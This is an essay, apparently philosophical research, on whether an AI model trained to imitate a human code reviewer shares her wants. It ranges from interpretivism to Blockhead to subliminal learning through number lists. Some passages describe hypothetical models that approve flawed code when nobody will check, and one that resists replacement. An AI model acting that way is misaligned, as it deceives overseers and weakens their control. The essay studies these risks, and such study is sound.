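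*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to an opponent's strategy and whose reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. If the player has only three actions, watching the two players follow fixed strategies gives two independent comparisons, which can't determine five weights. The paper therefore aims for a reward function that leads to approximately the same responses as the true one, even if the two functions differ.

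### More environments and better planners

Some ambiguity goes away when the observer sees the system in more environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how often each succeeds. Patients then start taking a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything the AI has seen so far. In one model, the first treatment now succeeds 80% of the time and the second 20%. In the other, the first succeeds 40% of the time and the second 80%. The AI wants patients to recover in either case, but an observer who has only seen it in the old environment can't tell which treatment it will now choose.

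A full policy would include what the AI does when someone tells it about the second drug. So matching behavior on all inputs, not just the tested ones, would remove this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is worse because it remains even after a full match.

Assuming the wrong planner can also produce a badly wrong answer. If the overseer is so tired on Friday afternoons that she approves 60% of the insecure changes she would normally reject, a method that assumes random errors will take her most frequent action to be the one she values most, and conclude that on Fridays she wants insecure software. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning the connection between behavior and rewards from data, by training a network on many examples of behavior paired with the rewards behind it. The network scores close to the maximum on an existing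 benchmark of flawed behavior. The method is a promising way to find out what people want, but someone has to know the rewards in the training data already, so it doesn't settle what makes it true that people want something.

People usually get better at what they are trying to do, so the way a system's behavior changes as it learns can be evidence of what it wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that some methods can recover the preferences of an agent that starts out acting badly and improves, while in other settings no such guarantee is possible. These guarantees assume that the agent is getting better at pursuing its reward, but an agent that got steadily worse at pursuing the opposite reward would leave the same record.

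### Can decision theory do the interpreting?

Philosophers have reached a similar result with a different argument. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a woman named Karla and tries to deduce what she believes, wants and means. They think the most promising method is to infer her preferences from her behavior, then use a representation theorem to derive her beliefs and desires from those preferences. But they argue that every available theorem either allows several interpretations, applies to no real person, or needs information that the physical facts don't supply.

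Davidson and Lewis both relied on Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which people have preferences about what might turn out to be true. But preferences in this theory fix only probabilities multiplied by utilities, not each separately. Suppose Karla is thinking about the coming week at her company, and we have two interpretations of her.

| | Great week | Ordinary week | Break-in |
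| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability, first interpretation | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Utility, first interpretation | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Probability, second interpretation | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Utility, second interpretation | 1.33 | 0 | −4 |

The products are 0.6, 0 and −0.6 in both cases, and both interpretations rank every piece of news Karla could get about the week in the same order. But they differ on whether she thinks an ordinary week or a great one is more likely, and on whether she considers a break-in fairly likely and bad, or less likely and twice as bad. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think there is normally a fact about such things. The ambiguity would disappear if there were no limit to how good or bad things could be for her, but it is hard to believe that only people with unlimited desires have beliefs.

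Savage's theorem does yield a single set of probabilities, by requiring preferences about acts that have the same result no matter what happens. If Karla thinks a meteorite might kill everyone, she must have a preference about some act whose result is the same whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. No such act is possible, so no choice could reveal that preference. Other theorists add facts about which of two things a person finds more likely, or about preferences between conditionals such as "if there's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if there's beef, there will be beer". The interpreter can offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, but can't offer her a choice between the two conditionals.

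In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) replies that Lewis never needed a theorem of this sort. On Elliott's reading, Lewis didn't try to get desires from preferences, or preferences from choices. Suppose Karl is cycling toward someone who is in the wrong lane. He would most like to change lanes, but he would rather continue than stop. To test whether he prefers continuing to stopping, we might prevent him from changing lanes and see what he does. But he would have to learn that he couldn't change lanes, and he might infer that the other cyclist couldn't either. Then he would stop, even though he prefers to continue as things stand.

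Lewis's account depends on how Karl would act after receiving any possible evidence. A state of Karl's counts as having beliefs $P$ and basic desires $U$ only if, after any evidence $e$, it would make him do what is best according to $P(\cdot\mid e)$ and $U$. Karl can be afraid of clowns even if he never sees one, because he would run if he did. These facts about what Karl would do are very close to what a policy records.

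Elliott shows that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's target differs from Lewis's mature theory, but that difference doesn't give the interpreter a single answer. Lewis thought that requiring an interpretation to fit behavior still left a very wide choice of interpretations, so he added "principles of humanity." These limit what people can want for its own sake, which hypotheses they find plausible before seeing any evidence, and which contents beliefs and desires can have. Whether behavior singles out one set of wants depends on these principles, which he only sketched.

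### Two Karls and an emerald

In *Representation and Rationality*, Buchanan and Dogramaci argue against the idea that the right interpretation of a person is the one that makes them most rational, given their evidence and their dispositions to act. They ask whether the same evidence can make more than one set of beliefs rational.

Suppose Karl has found a few green emeralds in a quarry, and it is rational for him either to believe that the next one will be green or to suspend judgment. Now imagine two Karls with the same evidence, who both like green and blue emeralds and both go looking for the next one. Bold Karl goes because he believes it will be green, while Cautious Karl goes partly because it might be blue. Buchanan and Dogramaci say that the two could have all the same dispositions to act. If so, evidence and action don't settle what Karl believes.

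As it stands, this example is doubtful. If someone offered the two Karls a bet on the color, Bold Karl should accept worse odds on green. They would bet alike only if we gave them different desires as well, and the example would then depend on the same trade-off between probability and utility as Karla's week. Buchanan and Dogramaci also use that trade-off in a stronger, more general argument, close to the one Speaks made against Stalnaker, that almost any beliefs will make sense of what Karl does if we pair them with the right desires.

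If the evidence makes only one set of beliefs rational, the interpreter can give Karl those beliefs and then choose whatever desires make his actions best, so Karl turns out to be perfectly rational. But if the overseer carelessly approves a change that plainly leaks passwords, the interpreter must say that she knew about the leak and wanted it, which is absurd because people make mistakes.

Elliott replies that Lewis never wanted to make Karl as rational as possible. We ordinarily expect people to be roughly rational but to make mistakes, and the best interpretation fits this expectation. This deals well with the careless approval. It helps less if several sets of beliefs are reasonable, because a looser standard of rationality allows more interpretations.

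*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects more bluntly that anything Karl did would trivially confirm Lewis's principles of charity and rationalization. This is true of rationalization by itself, because a reward of 1 for whatever Karl does and 0 for everything else makes any behavior rational. But charity constrains in advance roughly what Karl should want, so it would fit him badly if he kept burning his hand on the stove. The book's better objection to charity is that an interpreter who assumes Karl is basically like us will miss the ways in which he isn't.

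### Adding more constraints

The most obvious constraint to add is a stronger principle of charity. If A is food and B is poison, a charitable interpreter concludes that a system that always picks A wants food, not that it wants poison and mistakes A for it. This is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need, and it works well between people. However, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that three charitable people with different values would interpret Karla in three different ways. It is also unclear why a neural network should share our basic values, so charity is least reliable for neural networks, where we need it most.

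Lewis also thought that some contents are more natural than others, and that we should avoid attributing strange ones. His example of a strange desire is wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case wanting to live for an even number of weeks. A rule against such desires excludes many candidates, including a desire for exactly the list of verdicts that the overseer happens to give. But it doesn't favor either of the two interpretations of Karla's week, because they concern the same three outcomes and differ only in their numbers. It also doesn't help with the minus signs, since wanting secure software and wanting insecure software are equally natural.

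The philosopher J. R. G. Williams proposes that the right interpretation makes a person as responsive as possible to reasons, including moral ones. This would reverse many of the minus signs, because an agent who responds to moral reasons wants to protect users and doesn't want break-ins. It may even favor "wants secure software" over "wants to write what the overseer would write", if caring about users is the better response to reasons. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that most desires aren't like this. For example, there is no moral reason to prefer green emeralds to blue ones, so ethics doesn't settle which Karl prefers. They grant that a few desires may be unreasonable in themselves, such as wanting a saucer of mud for no further reason, but they doubt that there are enough of these to single out one interpretation. Oddly, the proposal would also credit the code-review model with the better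 want partly because that want is better.

The remaining option is to accept that nothing more needs settling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this idea to W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a translator hearing a stranger say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "attached part of a rabbit", and the stranger would say it on the same occasions either way. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Davidson treated many such differences as harmless, like recording the same temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Dennett accepted that two conflicting patterns can be equally real.

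The comparison with temperature works for doubled rewards and potential shaping, because neither changes which policy is better. It fails for the system that always picks A, because a helper who stops treating that system as a rational planner and starts treating it as a perverse one has to hand over B instead of A, while switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius requires no change in what the helper does. Lewis accepted indeterminacy only where the person really is unsettled, as in the confused desires of a compulsive thief, and took any further indeterminacy as a sign that a constraint was missing.

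### The same set or the same want

Suppose that a policy $\pi$ permits a set of interpretations $I(\pi)$, and that nothing outside the policy affects which ones are in the set. Then for a copy that fully matches its target,

$$\pi_{\text{copy}}=\pi_{\text{target}}\ \Rightarrow\ I(\pi_{\text{copy}})=I(\pi_{\text{target}}).$$

If the set contains only one interpretation, the copy wants exactly what its target wants. If it contains several, the answer depends on whether anything else determines which one is correct. On Quine's view nothing does, so the copy has every want that all the interpretations share, and where they differ, its wants are unsettled in the same way as the target's.

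Realists like Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think one of the interpretations is true of Karla even though her behavior doesn't show which. If they are right, the same set of interpretations can fit both the copy and the target even though the two want different things, just as two people can each be thinking of a number whose square is 4 when one is thinking of 2 and the other of −2. The overseer might want secure software while her perfect copy wants to write what she would write.

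The sets may also differ if the constraints use facts that aren't in the policy. On Elliott's reading, Lewis's mature theory uses such facts. In that theory, a desire is an inner state, and what it is a desire *for* depends on what that state typically does in creatures of the same kind. Karl could want fame because he is in the state that makes other people seek fame, even if it never has that effect on him. The overseer's kind is human beings, but the model's kind might be other copies of the same network or all language models, and the theory doesn't specify which.

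## Can two systems behave alike and still want different things?

Many philosophers have tried to show that behavior doesn't fix wants by describing two systems that act alike, though only one seems to have a certain want. Such an example refutes the claim about perfect copies only if the two systems really do have the same policy and different wants. Most of the famous examples are open to doubt on one of these points.

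### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine, now known as Blockhead, that can hold an hour's typed conversation by looking up its replies. A team of programmers lists every possible conversation of that length in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each later remark, it does the same with conversations that match the whole exchange so far. The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, but Block thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster.

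By "intelligence" Block means having thought or reason at all, and he says his machine has no mental states, so it has no desires either. A similar table could perfectly copy the overseer in the code-review example. A language model can read only a limited length of text, so its policy has a finite number of entries, and a big enough table could list them all. For each code change, the table would store her probabilities of approving or rejecting it. Its policy would be identical to hers, but if Block is right, it would have no desires.

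Block argues that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows performance to mislead, so he isn't giving "intelligent" a new meaning when he makes it depend on what goes on inside. In his example, Jones plays two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. His chess is brilliant, but nobody who learned the trick would call him a genius. Block thinks the machine is mindless because its processing is so simple, not because it copies, and he says a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as mindless. He rules out this kind of processing but doesn't say what kind intelligence requires, and he accepts that Martians could think by very different methods from ours.

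Nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ inputs of 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. One entry per atom would be enough only for inputs of up to 17 tokens, about a dozen English words. Block starts from $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives $10^{1500}$ possible hour-long conversations of 100 sentences. He points out that storing only one reply to each remark would make the table smaller, but it would still need about $10^{750}$ branches if the judge types half the sentences.

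### What to say about the table

Dennett responded to an early version of Block's argument at a conference in 1978. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids this explosion. Anything small enough to exist would then need a rich inner organization to respond so sensibly. For example, a real reviewer can't store a verdict for every program that leaks a password, so it has to detect what these programs have in common.

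Block replies that he needs only a logically possible machine, because the theory he is attacking concerns what intelligence *is*. He also argues that Dennett's amendment concedes that behavior alone is not enough, since a rule against explosive methods is a condition on what happens inside. The rule is also hard to state. If it forbids methods whose resource needs grow exponentially, people may break it too, because our own methods may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful. If it allows methods that postpone the explosion, a modified table might qualify. Most people ramble and lose concentration in long conversations, so a machine that only had to do as well as they do could combine a smaller table with a set of conversational tricks.

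Dennett is right that no such table could exist, but this shows only that behavior is excellent evidence of wants, and the claim about perfect copies requires more than that. If wanting things requires a rich inner organization, then that organization is part of what fixes wants, and behavior is a very reliable sign of it. If it doesn't, the table's impossibility is irrelevant. Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, raises a related problem for interpretivists. They hold that the concept of thought is independent of how thinking works internally, so it would be odd if that concept depended on how much information fits into the universe.

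An interpretivist can also accept that the table has beliefs and desires, as Cameron does. Following the philosopher William Child, she suggests that our intuition to the contrary comes from picturing a person who reads answers off a list without understanding them. But nobody inside Blockhead is doing this. The search is a low-level process, like the firing of neurons, and Child argues that we can't tell from its structure whether the whole machine has beliefs and desires. Cameron concedes only that the machine lacks one kind of creativity, because someone else has already had all its ideas. An interpretivist who takes this view can keep the claim about perfect copies, but has to say that an enormous list with a search rule wants secure software, which many people find harder to believe than any theory of desire.

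Hanoch Ben-Yami tries to avoid this consequence without appealing to the machine's internal workings. In Cameron's account, Ben-Yami compares the machine to Christian in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who woos Roxane with lines that Cyrano whispers to him. Ben-Yami argues that just as Christian has no gift for poetry, the machine has no capacity of its own to answer sensibly, because it would have produced nonsense if the programmers had typed nonsense. Cameron replies that every thinker would go wrong if whatever supports its thinking had turned out differently, and that once the table exists, its capacity to respond is stable and general.

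The remaining option is to add a condition on internal structure. This gives up the claim that the policy alone determines what a system wants, though how much is lost depends on the condition. Excluding lookup tables would weaken the claim only slightly, since two systems with the same policy would still want the same things if neither were a lookup table. But this condition wouldn't distinguish a network that works out whether code is safe from one that works out what the overseer would write, because both do plenty of processing.

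Block describes a device closer to the second network, a robot that deduces what you would do from a description of your psychology. If someone asks for your favorite philosopher, you think for a while and say "Heraclitus", while the robot deduces that you would make that sound and makes it. Block doubts that working with descriptions of your thoughts amounts to having them. But he admits that he gives only part of an argument, and that intuitions about such devices are easy to manipulate. William Lycan pointed out to him that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and standing inside a brain might also see nothing that looked like thinking. Even if the robot doesn't have your thoughts, it might have other wants, such as wanting to answer as you would.

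### The Martian marionette

Christopher Peacocke imagines a human body without a brain, called the Body, whose nerves are connected by radio to a computer on Mars. Martians have given the computer a vast but finite list of conditionals, each stating what a typical human would do given a certain history and current stimulation. The Body therefore speaks and acts as a human would in any circumstances. Peacocke thinks it is a marionette with no beliefs or desires.

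Byrne argues in *Interpretivism* that the Martians are misleading, although they make the example vivid. If we shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it in The Body's head, our opinion of The Body should stay the same. If the Martians' control did matter, an interpreter would first have to find out whether the Martians were real thinkers. They might be marionettes of the Venusians, who might be marionettes of the Plutonians, and the interpreter might never reach an answer.

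Even without the Martians, Peacocke objects that nothing in the computer is related in the way that beliefs, experiences, memories and intentions are related in people. This objection excludes more than lookup tables, because a system could do a great deal of processing and still lack states with those relations. Dennett, whom Cameron quotes, replies that if the computer controls only one body, The Body is a person whose silicon brain is in an unusual place. If one program coordinates many bodies, the program is the agent and has the wants. Cameron agrees that The Body can think, but objects that Dennett ignores the feature Peacocke relies on.

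She is also unconvinced by Dennett's suggestion that Blockhead "does its thinking at a strange time", like an Oscar Wilde who lay awake preparing witty replies. Wilde would have thought of his replies himself, but Blockhead's came from its programmers, who never had the thought that *this* sunrise is beautiful, because they weren't there to see it.

Byrne thinks Peacocke's verdict is debatable, but he shows that an interpretivist could accept it. If discovering that someone is a hollow shell would make us stop attributing beliefs and desires to them, we can let the ideal interpreter know what is inside. Interpretivists could then keep their theory, but they would have to give up the claim about perfect copies.

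### Two networks that draw the same skull

Real neural networks can also produce identical outputs with very different insides. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that take a pixel's position as input and output its color. Each network draws one picture, which shows the network's output at every pixel. The main example is a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation.

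Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same architecture as the Picbreeder network, started it from random weights, and trained it to imitate the color that the Picbreeder network gives at each pixel. The two networks produce skulls that look identical. The Picbreeder network uses mostly the same computation for the left and right sides, and has separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. The copy's internal structure is a disorganized patchwork, and the skull's symmetry appears only in the final layer.

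They then varied single weights in each network. In the target, one weight changed how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the copy, every weight they varied distorted the picture in a meaningless way. They considered whether combining the copy's neurons differently might reveal order, but further tests gave the same result. Kumar and colleagues call the copy an "imposter" and its internal organization a *fractured entangled representation*, because it splits what should be one computation into several and mixes computations that should be separate.

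So after quite ordinary training, a copy can match its target on the whole range of inputs one cares about and still work differently. This difference affects what happens when someone alters the weights, as further training does. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be observationally equivalent and still imply different results under an intervention.

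None of this shows that two systems with the same policy can want different things, because a network that only colors pixels doesn't seem to want anything. At most, the experiment concerns what a network *knows*, such as whether it represents the skull as symmetric. Dennett could accept the result, since he argued that very different processes can produce the same real pattern. The result counts against the claim about perfect copies only if wants depend on internal organization, and we can't learn from the experiment whether they do.

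How far the result extends is also uncertain. Kumar and colleagues compare the target to a human brain and the copy to a language model trained to mimic it, but they call this analogy imperfect. As evidence that language models have similar problems, they report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but got 10 when it added 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. That fault, however, showed in the model's behavior.

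### Pains and desires that never show

Some inner states seem to leave no trace in behavior. Byrne describes a walker who notices a rabbit in the grass, gives no sign of it and soon forgets. The walker believed for a moment that there was a rabbit ahead, yet behaved exactly as someone who missed the rabbit would have. But if the walker had met a rabbit hunter a minute later, they would have mentioned the rabbit. The two walkers have different policies, but nothing happened that would reveal the difference.

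Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. Cameron imagines Alex, who lies in a pub about having bought the last round, never confesses, and soon forgets about it. She would probably still tell the truth under some pressure, such as becoming convinced that her health depended on complete honesty.

Putnam's super-Spartans hide their pain by training themselves not to wince or cry out. In his most extreme version, they won't even admit that they are in pain. As Block explains, they have no disposition to behave as people in pain do, and this is a regularity as firm as a law rather than a passing decision. One can also imagine perfect actors who feel no pain but always behave as if they did. The two cases are meant to show that no disposition to behave is either necessary or sufficient for pain.

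Block connects these cases to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach's point that mental states produce behavior only in combination. Someone in pain who has normal preferences will groan, and so will someone who isn't in pain but has an overwhelming desire to seem to be. Similarly, the code-review model could behave the same way whether it wants secure software or wants to write what the overseer would write.

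The super-Spartans don't seem to have the same dispositions as people who feel no pain. If hiding the pain matters to them only up to a point, a large enough bribe or threat will make them admit it, so their policies are different. To match in every situation, they must care about hiding it more than about everything else combined. In expected-utility terms, hiding it must have infinite weight, and then even a one-in-a-billion chance of exposure outweighs everything else. A super-Spartan like this would refuse an anesthetic that might make him talk, however badly he needed an operation. Someone with no pain to hide would accept it, so their dispositions would still differ.

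He could avoid this by caring only about doing whatever a person without pain would do, including accepting the anesthetic. His responses could then match that person's for every input. But under the anesthetic he might still say that he had been in pain. The drug changes the state he is in, rather than just giving him a new input.

Block's distinction between dispositions and capacities helps here. To a first approximation, a disposition is a list of conditionals from inputs to outputs, while a capacity also mentions internal states:

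- Disposition: if input $i$ occurs, the system gives output $o$.
- Capacity: if the system is in state $s$ and input $i$ occurs, it gives output $o$.

A policy specifies what a system does in response to each input. Two systems with the same policy can still differ in what they would do after a change of mind that no input could bring about. Cameron says that a perfect deceiver's thoughts are interpretable because he could change his mind and decide to be sincere. This protects interpretivism, but not the claim about perfect copies, because it relies on facts that a shared policy can leave out.

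Someone who wants to keep that claim can instead deny that the hidden state exists. This is implausible for pain, which hurts however one behaves, but more plausible for desire. If no bribe, threat or perfect opportunity would ever lead the overseer to let thieves in, it is unclear what it would mean for her to secretly want them in, unless she daydreams about it or would feel pleased if it happened. Block thinks the standard objections refute behaviorist accounts of belief and desire as well as pain, but the super-Spartan example is better evidence against a behavioral account of pain than against one of desire.

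A clearer case is Cameron's example of a cosmologist with total locked-in syndrome, whom doctors have wrongly diagnosed as being in a coma. She lies awake wondering whether the universe will expand forever. Suppose she hopes it will, and another such patient hopes it will collapse. Neither can move, so they have the same policy but different hopes. Cameron answers that a brain implant could let the cosmologist move a cursor and tell us what she thinks. But then her wants depend on what she would do with outputs she doesn't have. This problem affects the overseer and her copy much less, because both can write whatever they like in a review.

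### Swampman, a drinks machine and Pierre

In Davidson's best-known example, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact physical replica of Davidson. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson, a leading interpretivist, still denies that it has any thoughts or desires, because it lacks the history he thinks they require. For example, it can't recognize his friends, since it has never met them. Swampman matches Davidson far more closely than any trained model could, since it shares every internal detail as well as his policy.

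Cameron suspects that Davidson is wrong and that Swampman can think from the start. If Swampman would instead become a thinker after a few years of living Davidson's life, then the required history of contact with the world is easy to acquire. The marionette could start as a baby and seem to learn about its surroundings while a computer on Mars controlled it throughout. This marionette would satisfy a condition on history, so such a condition can't replace one on internal structure.

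Dennett made a similar point about a drinks machine in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987). In the United States, the machine goes into a certain state whenever someone inserts a quarter. If a metal slug of the right size puts it into that state, that is a mistake. Its owners then move it to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which put it into the same state. That state now registers a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter would cause a mistake. The machine's mechanism and policy haven't changed. What the state represents depends on the job people have given the machine, and Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about it. He holds the same view of people, with natural selection in place of the owners.

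Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, separates beliefs that depend on a person's surroundings from beliefs that don't. His example is Pierre, who believes that the city he has heard of as "Londres" is pretty. That city is London, so Pierre believes that London is pretty. If Pierre had been psychologically identical but in different surroundings, the city might have been Bristol, and he would have believed that Bristol was pretty. Lewis's interpretation of a person includes only the narrow belief, which is in the head, governs behavior, and is the same in both cases.

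The distinction limits what these examples show about wants. Two copies of the code-review model at two companies have the same policy. They might want different things in the ordinary sense, since each wants its own company's software to be secure, but in the narrow sense both want the software they review to be secure. The drinks machine and Pierre therefore leave open whether a policy fixes narrow wants. Swampman is a bigger problem for that claim if one agrees with Davidson, who credits it with no wants of either kind.

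This doesn't have to be a problem for interpretivists. Byrne argues that an ideal interpreter would interpret two subjects differently only if they *or their surroundings* differed physically. That principle is much weaker than the claim about perfect copies.

### Karl and others of his kind

Lewis also came to think that he had posed his original problem too individualistically. In another postscript, he compares Karl to a defective pocket calculator. In the Texas Instruments 58C, a certain hardware state $S$ counts as storing the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of what $S$ does in calculators of that model. One unit has a factory fault, so $S$ plays a different role in it. If we considered this unit by itself, we would have no reason to interpret $S$ as storing that number. Lewis says that $S$ stores the number anyway, because the unit is still a 58C.

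David Lewis thinks that people are similar. To interpret a person, whom he calls Karl, we need a scheme that assigns beliefs and desires to physical states, and the best scheme has to work well for Karl's kind as a whole. Karl could therefore be in a state that counts as wanting fame even if he never seeks it.

Suppose the company trains a thousand copies of one network to imitate a thousand different reviewers. In nearly all of them, a certain internal state makes the network write whatever will please the programmer. In the copy trained to imitate the overseer, the same state makes it reject insecure code. If we take the thousand copies as its kind, Lewis's theory could imply that this copy wants to please programmers, although it has the same policy as the overseer, who has no such want. If its kind is all language models, the theory might give a different answer. Where the choice of kind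 is unclear and the best schemes disagree, Lewis says the wants are indeterminate. We may then attribute to the system only the wants that all the schemes assign or, "more daringly", every want that any of them assigns.

Lewis admits it seems strange that what Karl wants should depend on what happens inside other people. He calls his view a compromise. Karl's desires are still his own internal states, and a state can only rarely fail to play its usual role. The behavior of an ordinary member of a kind is therefore still a good guide to what it wants, but a network trained to copy one engineer might not be an ordinary member.

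## What follows for a model trained to imitate?

If a policy fixes what a system wants, a perfect copy of a person wants what that person wants. In full, the argument is:

1. The copy and its target have the same policy.
2. Nothing outside a system's policy affects which interpretations of it are correct.
3. So the same interpretations are correct for the copy and for the target (from 1 and 2).
4. A system wants what the correct interpretations attribute to it, and nothing else.
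5. So the copy wants what the target wants (from 3 and 4).

Premise 1 is that the match is full. No test can establish this, but we can suppose it for the sake of argument. Premise 4 is interpretivism. The idea behind it, which Byrne calls a bold conjecture, is that our best judgments of what someone wants always match what they really want, and that we can know this by reflection alone. Premise 2 is a separate claim, and several leading interpretivists would reject it.

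| View | Premise 2 | Premise 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dennett | accepts most of it, but thinks surroundings help to fix what a want is about | accepts |
| Davidson | rejects, because history and surroundings count | accepts |
| Lewis's mature theory | rejects, because inner states and the system's kind count | accepts |
| Narrow dispositional account | accepts | accepts, with "dispositions to act" in place of "interpretations" |
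| Broad dispositional account | rejects, because thoughts and feelings count | accepts, with a wider set of dispositions |
| Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's realism | can accept | rejects, because one interpretation may be true without behavior showing which |

The argument is strongest on the narrow dispositional account. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that this account and interpretivism differ mainly in emphasis, since on both, what a system wants depends on how it is disposed to act. On Dennett's view, the argument still supports the slightly weaker conclusion that the copy wants the software *it reviews* to be secure, whichever company owns that software.

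### A copy that is almost exact

Real copies do not fully satisfy premise 1. Suppose the code-review model matches the overseer exactly except on one input in a million, where its divergence from her is 10 nats (the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms). If she is certain to reject the change in that input, the model rejects it with probability $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, so it almost always approves.

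The average loss hardly registers this. It is the overseer's own randomness plus the average divergence from her, so the rare disagreement adds only

$$10^{-6}\times 10 = 0.00001 \text{ nats.}$$

Yet if the company runs the model on a billion code changes, about 1,000 of them will be inputs of this kind.

A test on 5,000 changes has a 0.5% chance of including even one such change, and the company would need to test about 3 million for a 95% chance. The engineers couldn't notice the problem in the average loss either. If every change were borderline, with the overseer rejecting 70% of them, the loss on a single review would have a standard deviation of about 0.39. Even after 1.5 billion reviews, chance alone would shift the average by 0.00001.

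Interpretivists and dispositionalists attribute wants based on the whole policy, including its behavior on inputs that almost never arrive, so a low loss doesn't determine what a model wants. Two models could have the same loss, each departing from the overseer on one input in a million. One might approve flawed changes on scattered occasions that have nothing in common, while the other approves them exactly when it can tell that nobody will check.

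Dennett's test for real patterns distinguishes the two models. Listing the first model's 1,000 exceptions among a billion changes takes about 21,000 bits, and no shorter description exists. So the best interpretation is that the model wants secure software and very occasionally slips, as people do. The second model's exceptions fit into one short sentence, "it approves flawed code when nobody will check", which is good evidence that it wants something else.

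The loss can also be high when wants don't differ. A model that agreed with all the overseer's verdicts but phrased its reviews differently might have an extra loss of several nats per review. We would still say that it wanted secure software if the overseer did.

### Where the two descriptions come apart

If a model's behavior fully matches its overseer's, "wants secure software" and "wants to write what the overseer would write" fit that behavior equally well, provided that the first description also includes the overseer's blind spots and lapses. If the match is incomplete, the two descriptions can predict different behavior, for example when two models are both better than the overseer at spotting flaws but one has the first want and the other has the second.

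| Input | Model that wants secure software | Model that wants to write what she would write | The overseer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky change with a forged note in which she approves it | rejects | may approve, taking the note as evidence | rejects |
| Leaky change late on a Friday, when she is tired | rejects | approves 60% of the time | approves 60% of the time |
| A kind of flaw she has never learned to see | rejects | approves | approves |
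| "Another reviewer catches twice as many flaws. Should it replace you?" | says yes | asks for a month's trial | asks for a month's trial |

A model that cares about security is the better copy of her only in the case of the forged note. In every other case in the table, the model that wants to write what she would write is closer to her, because it reproduces her mistakes and her attachment to her job.

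Imitation training therefore penalizes a concern for security wherever the overseer falls short of it. On the Friday changes, a model that rejects with probability 0.99 has an average loss of 2.77, compared with 0.67 for a model that approves 60% of the time. If one change in a thousand is of this kind, the difference adds about 0.002 to the average loss over all changes. That is about 200 times the loss added by the much more alarming fault in the model that was wrong on one input in a million.

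Instead of producing the second want, training could produce a model that wants secure software and has the overseer's lapses built in. An interpreter who knows only the policy can say that the overseer and the copy both want secure software and make more mistakes late in the week. But the overseer's mistakes come from being tired, and the network doesn't get tired. An engineer who looked inside might find that it reads the date on the change and raises its chance of approving on Fridays. That is easier to understand if the model wants to write what she would write. On a narrow dispositional account, this discovery is irrelevant to what the model wants, which I think many people would find hard to accept.

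### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

So far the danger has been that a copy agrees with its target on nearly everything and still has different wants. Imitation can also go the other way, so that training on a tiny and apparently irrelevant part of the target's behavior passes on a preference. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

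1. Researchers instruct a *teacher* model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train a *student* on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction.
4. They ask the student about its favorite animal.

The student often names the cat as its favorite animal, but how often depends heavily on how researchers train it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat 3% of the time. A student trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, named it 87% of the time when the add-on was as restricted as possible. The researchers also asked the students for things like short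 stories and counted how often the teacher's animal appeared. Many students gave "Qwen", the name of the model itself, as their favorite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in these responses.

Training on number lists can pass on a teacher's love of cats partly because student and teacher usually start from the same weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) restates a theoretical result of Cloud and colleagues for this case. A single, small enough training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever their topic, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. The same weights produce number lists and answers about animals, so training on the lists also changes the answers.

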